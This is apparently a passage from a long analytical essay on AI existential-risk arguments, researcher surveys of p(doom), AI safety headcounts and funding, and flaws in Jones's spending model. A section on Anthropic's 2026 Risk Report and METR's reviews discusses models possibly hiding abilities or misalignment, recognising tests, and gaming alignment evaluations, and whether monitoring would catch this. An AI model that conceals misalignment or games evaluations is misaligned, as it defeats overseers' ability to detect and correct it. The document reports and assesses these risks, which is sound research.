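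How the risk falls as spending rises matters even more. In Jones's main scenario, the risk is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the removable risk that remains. Spending a full year's US output, spread over ten years, would eliminate half of the removable risk, cutting the total from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

The log-odds formula gives a fairly similar answer for an effort of this size. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, 600 of them cost $300 million. Raising that spending to a tenth of US output would cut the risk to about 0.4 percent. But the two approaches differ by a factor of about 3,000 on how many lives the next researcher would save. The log-odds formula gives 13,200, while Jones's curve gives four or five for ten years' work.

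The gap arises because, with logarithmic returns, most of the benefit comes from the first researchers, while on Jones's curve they achieve no more than those who join much later. Growing the field from 600 people to 60,000 would cost only about a tenth of a percent of US output, so on Jones's curve it would lower the next researcher's value by less than 1 percent. The log-odds formula gives a 99 percent drop at the same risk. If Jones's curve is right, the neglectedness argument has almost no force.

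Jones chose the curve to study economy-wide spending and did not apply it to individual researchers. Cotton-Barratt's reasoning about fields where people solve the easy problems first is a better guide to a small field, but it supports only the general shape of the curve and does not show that b is 0.1. The shape also affects whether spending nothing can be best. Logarithmic returns make the first few researchers look valuable at any risk above zero. But in about a third of Jones's ten million simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, usually because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

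Such calculations can also go wrong by confusing the average effect per researcher with the effect of adding one more. The career post originally divided the whole field's expected effect by the number of researchers, and now includes a correction prompted by the comment. With b = 0.1 and a 1 percent risk today, growth from one researcher to 600 would already have saved an average of about 117,000 lives per researcher, nine times as many as the next researcher would save.

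Most people who join the field will achieve less than its average. If a tenth of the researchers did nine-tenths of the useful work, each of the others would account for about 1,500 lives rather than the average of 13,200. The career post argues that people who don't yet know which group they will be in should expect the average. Those who learn that they are not among the best may do more good elsewhere.

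The value of b could also be negative. Commenters on the post suggest that safety research could give decision-makers a false sense of security, draw more people into capability research, or fix small failures that would have prompted stronger precautions. Suppose extra work has a one-in-three chance of raising the odds of catastrophe by as much as it would otherwise lower them. The expected value of b then falls by two-thirds, and so does every figure in the last column of the table.

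Uncertainty about b also affects the charge that AI safety is a "Pascal's mugging", named after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises an enormous reward that will almost certainly never come. People often reply that the risk from AI is not tiny. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that this reply does not answer the charge, which depends on the chance that a particular action averts the disaster. In the table, that chance is 1 in 24,000 when the risk is 50 percent, and it would be far smaller if b were far smaller. Thornley nevertheless thinks an individual's chance of making a difference is high enough to take seriously.

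### What each argument needs

| | Utilitarian | Neglectedness | High p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | Future people count, and the future could be long and good | Returns diminish, and few people are at work | Catastrophe is likely unless people act |
| Whom it can persuade | People who care about distant generations, even if they think the risk is low | People deciding where to work or give | People who care about those alive today |
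| What it supports | Research, and long delays if they lower the risk | Research or policy work, whichever has fewer people | Research at middling risk, slowing or a halt near certainty |
| What would defeat it | Strong evidence that humanity will not last long anyway, or that future lives would be mostly bad | Evidence that the field is already large, or that extra people achieve nothing | Strong evidence that the risk is low |

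A government that followed the utilitarian argument would have to do more than one that followed either of the others. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object that the argument would justify reducing existential risk even if this required extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They conclude that democratic governments cannot base policy on it, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now.

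People with very different values can accept the neglectedness argument, but it implies nothing about how fast capabilities should advance. One person could follow it into technical research and another into campaigning for a halt, if few people were working on either.

The high-p(doom) argument needs the least philosophy and depends the most on new evidence. If good evidence lowered someone's estimate from 50 percent to 0.1 percent, the value of one more researcher would fall by a factor of 250. For a total utilitarian, the same evidence would reduce the value by the same factor, but the value would start so high that the work might still come first.

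### Where the arguments conflict

A utilitarian who puts the risk from AI at 1 percent and counts 10¹⁴ future lives has good reason to support safety research. So does someone who puts the risk at 50 percent and counts only people alive today. They may disagree about whether to delay AI, though, and the utilitarian may be the one who favors delay, despite estimating a lower risk.

Suppose that delaying superintelligence by ten years would remove a twentieth of the risk, but that 600 million people would die during those years. Suppose also that safe superintelligence, once it arrived, would keep everyone alive for a very long time. For the utilitarian, the delay cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.95 percent, which saves 50 billion future lives in expectation, far more than the 600 million lost while waiting. For the second person, going ahead now gives each of eight billion people a 50 percent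 chance of surviving, so four billion survive in expectation. Waiting gives the remaining 7.4 billion a 52.5 percent chance, so only about 3.9 billion survive. The second person should therefore oppose the delay, despite having a p(doom) fifty times as high as the utilitarian's.

The result would reverse if the delay removed a tenth of the risk instead of a twentieth, or if AI improved health much less. Jones describes a similar finding from an earlier model, in which fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. *'The AI Dilemma'*, which summarizes and extends that model, shows that the case for accepting high risks weakens when people can pause and work on safety first.

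The same two people may also disagree about which disasters to prevent. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed seven billion people but left survivors who could rebuild would be seven-eighths as bad as extinction for someone who counts only the living. For the utilitarian, it would be less than a hundredth of a percent as bad if civilization fully recovered. The utilitarian would therefore put far more effort into preventing extinction or a permanent loss of control.

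A different conflict arises when the field grows. Suppose someone puts the risk at 1 percent, counts only people alive today, and joins because there are only 600 researchers. They could instead save 132 lives by donating. As more people join, each newcomer adds less, and the newcomers' work also lowers the remaining risk. Once the field has about 40,000 people, staying saves no more lives than leaving to earn and donate. At 60,000, one more researcher saves about 84 lives.

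The person who leaves may still believe the danger remains. A colleague who started with a risk of 50 percent would still expect one more researcher to save about 3,200 lives, and one who counted 10¹⁴ future lives would expect about a million. Both would stay and might think the person who left had lost their nerve, although all three applied the same formula. Someone who plans a whole career on neglectedness should use the number of researchers expected over that career rather than today's number, because the field may soon be crowded if everyone responds to the same outdated headcount.

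People who share this framework can therefore still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how high the risk is, how much effort already goes into reducing it and what more effort would achieve, whose lives count, and whether delay makes AI safer.

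## How high researchers put the risk, and what they want done

Published estimates of p(doom) range from near zero to near certainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01 percent for LeCun to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Bengio at 20 percent and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10 to 25 percent. But people who give public estimates may not be typical of their field. Surveys cover more of the field's ordinary researchers, and several also include questions about how much priority safety should have.

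### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Participation rose from 352 to 738 to 2,778, while the response rate fell from about 21 to 17 to 15 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the two later surveys and compares them with the first. The surveys show how opinion developed, but the latest is three years old, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

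Participants had to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5 percent in every wave. The mean fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023. AI Impacts also put more direct questions about extinction to randomly chosen groups. These are the 2023 answers:

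| What the question asked about | Participants | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, supposing such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same disaster, caused by people's inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
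| The same disaster from any AI-related cause, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause the disaster, so it can't be more likely than the disaster itself. Yet the group asked the narrower question gave higher answers, perhaps because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The effect is smaller than it looks from the medians. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median doubled even though the share answering 10 percent or more rose by only four points.

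The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. In the log-odds formula from the worked comparison, using the mean of 16.2 percent instead of the median of 5 percent nearly triples the value of adding one safety researcher.

In 2023, 68 percent of participants thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Senior and junior researchers gave similar answers.

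AI Impacts also asked how much society should prioritise safety research compared with how much it does now. The share who wanted it prioritised more was 49 percent in 2016, 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. Far fewer favoured slower progress. In 2023, 35 percent said a slower pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 27 percent chose the current pace and 39 percent a faster one. These figures imply that at least about 35 percent of researchers wanted more safety research but did not choose a slower pace.

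### Forecasts from 2026

More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers for forecasts. It also includes "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities in May and June 2026:

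| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who gave the rapid scenario a one-in-four chance, and otherwise expected slow progress, would put the risk by 2100 at 4 percent. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. A world where AI advances quickly might differ in other ways, such as fiercer competition, so the fivefold difference by 2100 is not an estimate of what a deliberate slowdown would achieve.

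These forecasts differ somewhat from estimates of p(doom), because humanity could recover from losing 10 percent of its people, and it could permanently lose control of its future without mass deaths. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe on this scale by 2100 and a 3 percent chance that it would cause extinction. Superforecasters gave 2.1 percent and 0.38 percent. If extinction still accounts for about a quarter of the risk, the 2026 experts' range of 2 to 10 percent implies a 0.5 to 2.5 percent chance of extinction.

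The panel's experts are more hopeful about AI than the public but also more likely to expect serious accidents. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5 percent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. But the median expert also gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 35 percent for the public.

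### What researchers worry about

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field got answers from 111 AI experts on how far they agreed with common beliefs about AI risk, including whether researchers should take catastrophe seriously. Two-thirds were academics, about 16 percent worked in industry and about 9 percent were safety researchers. The last three columns give each group's average answer, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

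| Statement | Share of all participants who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

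The first two shares add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent of participants must have agreed both that people exaggerate catastrophic risks and that researchers should be concerned about them. People in industry were the least likely to think safety work a waste of time, although there were only about 18 of them.

Views on risk were closely related to when people wanted AGI, which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Participants who wanted to build it soon tended to agree that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, averaging 3.4, while those who would never build it averaged 1.8. Most safety researchers wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon". The survey can't show which belief came first. Fear of losing control may make people want to wait, but people eager for AGI may also find it easier to believe they could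 switch it off.

Field suggests that some sceptics doubt the risk because they don't know the safety literature. Participants who knew more about instrumental convergence, a key step in MIRI's argument, were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers, and people who are already worried may read more about safety.

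Field's figures on participants' familiarity with instrumental convergence are also inconsistent. According to the abstract, only 21 percent had heard of it. In the detailed results, 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The other 37 percent knew at least a little about it, so the abstract's figure must be too low.

A small experiment in the same survey also counts against the idea that unfamiliarity explains much. Participants read one of four randomly chosen passages, including a warning about alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Their opinions barely changed, whichever passage they read. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey.

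A much larger survey seems to give a very different picture. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers, given in summer 2024. In response to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent). Just 9 percent of participants thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

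O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a "normal" technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The 3 percent figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, a separate category, and someone worried about malicious use may be thinking of an engineered pandemic. More importantly, a person's greatest worry may not be the worst thing they consider possible. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent might still worry more about misinformation because it is already happening.

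The AI Impacts survey had a similar result when it asked about more than extinction. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 86 percent of participants considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, the highest share for any of 11 scenarios. The two surveys therefore had mostly similar results on everyday harms, but they asked about extinction differently, and each method has a bias. Asking for a probability of extinction makes people consider something they might never have mentioned, which is one of O'Donovan and colleagues' objections to it. An open question about a single worry doesn't record people's other concerns.

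### Why researchers want more safety work

None of these surveys asked people who wanted more safety research to explain why, so nobody knows how many of them hold the utilitarian, neglectedness or high-p(doom) argument. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 70 percent wanted more safety research, but only 58 percent gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5 percent or more. If the randomly chosen groups who answered these questions were comparable, at least 12 percent of researchers wanted more safety research despite an estimate below 5 percent, and at least 32 percent despite an estimate below 10 percent. A high p(doom) therefore can't be the reason for all of the support.

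People with low estimates might accept the utilitarian argument, but it is at least as likely that many were thinking of ordinary harms, since the question defined safety research broadly, as work to minimise the potential risks of AI systems. Half of the 2023 participants saw an extra example about bias in AI, but it made no difference to their answers.

The question that came closest to testing the neglectedness argument was about Russell's warning that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet participants did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. Most researchers apparently thought the problem was important but did not conclude that one more person working on it would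 do unusually much good. They may have thought the work was too difficult or that it was too early to start.

Interviews give more detail, mainly about reasons for scepticism, such as the beliefs that AGI is too far away or that people could turn it off. In 2022, Vael Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk to around 100 AI experts and asked what they thought. Field later used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 of these interviews, and turned the most common ones into the survey's statements. Some of Field's own participants explained their priorities in writing. One considered unethical corporations a more pressing danger than an evil AI, and another was more concerned about slow harms to society, such as growing inequality. People with these concerns could support much safety work without accepting any of the three arguments.

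Other surveys show that even people who doubt that AGI is close often want caution. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In it, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and 77 percent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. The second question made caution an easy choice because it did not ask what respondents would give up for it.

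### How far to trust the numbers

People who seem to disagree about p(doom) may be estimating different things. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports three estimates from people who have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave a chance above 10 percent that humanity goes extinct within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 percent without a time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. One person's estimates can also differ by outcome. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, but the figure often quoted for him is 46 percent, his estimate that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

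Wording also has large effects on forecasts unrelated to extinction. Participants in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date moved to 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. If wording can shift researchers' forecasts about their own subject by 69 years, small differences in their extinction estimates mean very little.

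The survey results also depend on who takes part. *Thousands of AI Authors* found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but nobody can check the opinions of those who didn't answer. Suppose the 15 percent who took part in 2023 gave an average risk of 16.2 percent, and the other 85 percent would have given 5 percent. The true average would be only 6.7 percent. Smaller samples can be much further off. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their median before the event was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median, mostly because people who attend such events already care about the subject.

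Field's response rate was about 10 percent, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the study. O'Donovan and colleagues invited almost 100,000 people to take their survey and analysed answers from about 4 percent of them. Participants in forecasting tournaments may be unrepresentative too. In the 2022 tournament, 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, where AI risk is a common topic, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. This may explain part of the gap between the two groups' estimates.

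Superforecasters have better records in general, but they have underestimated AI progress. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent*, those in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI test results that models had achieved by 2025. The experts gave 24.6 percent. The newer panel has also underestimated the pace at least once. In spring 2026 its median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Since the panel considers rapid progress about five times as dangerous as slow progress, people who underestimate the speed will probably underestimate the risk as well.

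More discussion does not seem to bring the two sides together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about the danger tried to find out why. The concerned group, all experts in the subject, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. Neither group's forecast changed much, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

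Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of similar cases, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. AI extinction has no past cases and no accepted theory, so forecasters have only their judgement, which nobody can test. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1 percent chance, another gives it 10 percent, and nothing happens, the evidence favours the first by only 99 to 90. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments need a better justification than this before restricting what people may do, and should choose policies that make sense over a wide range of risk levels.

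Scott Alexander has defended putting numbers on such events. A probability expresses how likely someone thinks something is, even if they know little about it, and a word like "unlikely" can hide the difference between 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Governments also have to decide what to do whether or not they estimate the risk, and one that does nothing is acting as if the risk were low. These are good reasons to state estimates, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that they don't make any particular estimate accurate.

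How much the inaccuracy matters depends on the decision. In the worked comparison, with 600 researchers and only living people counted, one more researcher would save about 213,000 lives in expectation if the risk is 20 percent, and about 1,600 if it is 0.12 percent. Both figures are well above the 132 lives that a donor could save, so the concerned and the sceptical could agree to fund more research. But they could not agree on a ten-year delay, during which the earlier example supposed 600 million people would die, because removing a 0.12 percent risk entirely would save only about 10 million of the people now alive.

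Whose estimate a government uses matters even more when a policy has a fixed threshold. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many risk management frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Williams's estimate of 70 percent is far above that threshold, while the 2026 panel's estimate of 1 percent by 2030, even with rapid progress, is far below it.

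### Judging the systems that exist now

The surveys mostly cover AI that nobody has built yet. AI companies and outside evaluators also assess the risk from current models, using test results and records of the models' behaviour. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document.

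Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all situations without anyone having noticed. If a model misbehaves only in certain situations, Anthropic thinks monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It says they would only be "somewhat likely" to stop a model with a hidden, general misalignment, so its argument depends heavily on no such model existing. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies could appear suddenly as models grow.

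Three METR researchers assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the alignment training or the safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

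The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR could not check the company's evidence independently. Anthropic could veto publication, but the reviewers made no redactions and did not change their conclusions. METR had more access for a second assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the danger that AI systems greatly speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

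Better access would not solve every problem, because there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

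A low risk from the July 2026 models is compatible with every estimate in the surveys, and even with MIRI's figure of over 90 percent, which is about superintelligence. METR's reason for the rating, the models' limited ability, matters more here than the rating itself, because it will keep them safe only until they improve. If the reviewers had instead found that alignment training kept the models safe, that would have been evidence against a high p(doom), because the same methods might work on stronger systems.

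## How much is spent on AI safety, and how much would be enough

The worked comparison used a figure of 600 safety researchers. This matches a September 2025 count of about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research, with another 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. (One full-time equivalent is one full-time job, or several part-time jobs that add up to one.) In a similar count in 2022, there were 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work. The accuracy of the count matters because if there were really 1,200 researchers, one more would do only half as much good as in the comparison.

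### Counting the people

The 2025 count covers about 70 technical organisations and 45 to 50 non-technical ones. Its compiler found them through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's safety staff from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. These informed guesses include 50 technical researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 31 at METR and 30 at Google DeepMind.

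By these figures, technical staff grew by 21 percent a year and non-technical staff by about 30 percent. But the calculation assumes that every organisation has had as many staff as it has now since it opened. Google DeepMind therefore counts as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, although one person who was in the field in 2015 remembers at most 30 worldwide even then. This assumption overstates the early numbers and understates the growth. The comparison with 2022 overstates the growth, because part of the rise from 400 to 1,100 comes from organisations that the older list had missed.

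Critics also point out that the count covers people who work at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. It misses university researchers who do relevant work under another name, many Chinese institutes, and company staff who spend only part of their time on safety. It also overcounts in places. It lists 25 people at a Cambridge research centre where, according to a staff member, perhaps a quarter of the work concerns the risks of advanced AI. On balance, the count is probably too low. Estimates for past years have kept rising as more organisations are found, and if this continues, the estimate for the technical field in 2025 will rise to between 900 and 1,200 people.

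The largest gap is probably inside the AI companies. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reports that about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full-time on safety, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The 2025 count had 85 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Replacing those 85 with Olson's 373 would bring the technical field to almost 900. If the risk is 1 percent, one more researcher would then save about 8,800 lives in expectation instead of 13,200. Mentat notes, however, that the column's figure isn't based on a clear definition of safety work, so some of the difference may come from counting other kinds of job.

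Company publications are a poor substitute for a headcount. One attempt to sort them by topic found that the share about safety was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. But the count left out many posts on Anthropic's separate alignment site, and companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable.

If 2025 growth rates continue, AI safety will have about 730 technical and 650 non-technical staff in late 2026. Companies can also change the total quickly. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work. Capability research has probably grown faster. OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, though many of them do not do research. Because the neglectedness formula counts only safety researchers,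 it can show safety becoming less neglected even as safety's share of AI work shrinks.

### Counting the money

Philanthropic spending is the easiest to add up. The table gives estimates, in millions of dollars, of what the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | 60 | 350 |
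| OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns part of OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Smaller funders | about 25 | about 50 |
| Total | about 550 | about 1,800 |

If these expectations hold, funding will have more than tripled in a year. The 2026 figures are uncertain, though. Longview's is double what it moved in the first half of the year, the OpenAI Foundation's is a guess at how much of a $1 billion budget will go to AI, and a few grants may be counted twice because some funders give through others.

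Government spending is harder to total. The 2025 count lists 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At the $500,000 per person used in the worked comparison, they would cost about $70 million a year. The 373 company staff in Olson's figures would cost about $190 million. Adding philanthropy brings the total to roughly $2 billion in 2026, excluding the companies' computing power.

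That last item could be large. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they divide their computing power, and gave the company's own figures. Safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), though one week at one company may not be typical. At that share, every $10 billion spent on research computing would include $600 million for safety, more than philanthropists gave to the whole field in 2025. Yet 6 percent is less than a third of the 20 percent that OpenAI pledged in 2023, and less than a fifth of the one-third share that Bengio and colleagues called for.

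It is fairer to compare safety with the rest of the research effort than with what companies spend on building AI, though people who think safety is underfunded often make the second comparison. By Anthropic's 6 percent figure, other research gets about 16 times as much computing power as safety. By Olson's 3.4 percent figure, the four companies it covers employ about 28 other people for each one who works on safety. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, about 400 times the philanthropic total. But most of that money buys data centres and chips that will serve customers for years, and safety researchers use some of the same machines, so it is a poor measure of how much goes into making models more capable.

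Showing that AI safety gets too little money requires an estimate of what an additional dollar would achieve. Even a fair ratio of safety to capability spending isn't enough. Airlines, for example, spend far more on flying than on investigating crashes, but that alone doesn't mean they should investigate more.

### Jones's benchmark

Jones estimates how much would be enough using the methods that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution, and counts only the benefits to people alive today. These agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual US output per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over two decades, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or between 5 and 6 percent of output.

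The figure looks less strange when compared with the response to the coronavirus pandemic. The United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output, mostly because people stayed at home and businesses closed, when faced with a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount.

The $100,000 is what a person should pay to remove the whole risk. Real spending would remove only part of it, so the full model adds a measure of effectiveness, written ξ (the Greek letter xi). It is the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a whole year's output on safety. If the country spends Y years' worth of output in total:

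remaining risk = unremovable risk + removable risk × (1 − ξ)^Y

In Jones's main scenario, which the worked comparison used, ξ is 0.5. Safety spending is optimal when another dollar of it is worth exactly the consumption people give up for it. Jones puts the optimal amount at 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

Jones ran ten million simulations, drawing each input at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from none to all, ξ from 0 to 0.99, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. When Jones gave some weight to one future generation, the share of runs at or above 1 percent rose to 84.2 percent. Raising the maximum risk to 10 percent instead had a similar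 effect.

In all but 1.8 percent of the original runs, the right amount to spend is either nothing or at least 1 percent of output. Today's $2 billion is less than a hundredth of 1 percent of US output, so in this model the right amount is almost always either zero or more than a hundred times current spending.

### An error in the full model

The results above come from Jones's draft of March 2025, and they seem to contain an accounting mistake. Spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years costs 1.58 years of output, or about $134,000 per American. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The recommended policy therefore costs about four times as much as its benefit is worth by Jones's own standard.

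The problem is that the model includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. The table shows some of Jones's results alongside the value of the safety that the first dollar buys when all ten years' costs are included. If that value is less than a dollar, the best amount to spend is zero.

| Scenario | Best yearly spending in the draft | Safety bought by the first dollar, corrected |
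|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 15.8% of output | $0.42 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | $0.85 |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.2% | $0.14 |
| ξ = 0.8 | 12.5% | $0.98 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | $1.27 |

With the correction, spending is worthwhile in roughly one in six runs over the full ranges of the simulation, compared with two in three in the draft. The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), repeats in its abstract that spending at least 1 percent of output is justified in most of the scenarios considered. The simpler argument from $100,000 per person isn't affected by the mistake, but it sets only an upper limit on what people should pay.

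The corrected main scenario is fairly close to the threshold at which safety spending is justified, so modest changes would justify it again. A risk above about 2.4 percent would be enough, and the median researcher in the AI Impacts surveys put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment at 5 percent or more. Counting people outside the United States would also be enough. The model leaves them out, although American safety research would protect them too. Even if their lives were valued at a tenth of an American life, including them would more than triple the benefit.

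### How productive the next dollar is

A more important assumption is the shape of Jones's curve, on which the first billion dollars achieves only slightly more than the thousandth billion. For a field that gets $2 billion, it helps to ask the smaller question of whether doubling the budget would be worth the cost.

An extra $2 billion a year for ten years would cost each American about $60. If a life is valued at $10 million, that is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by six in a million. For someone who puts the risk at 1 percent, that means removing about 1/1,700 of it. On Jones's curve, the extra money would remove less than half that much, so the doubling would not be worthwhile. On the log-odds formula with b = 0.1, it would remove about 7 percent of the risk, more than a hundred times the required reduction.

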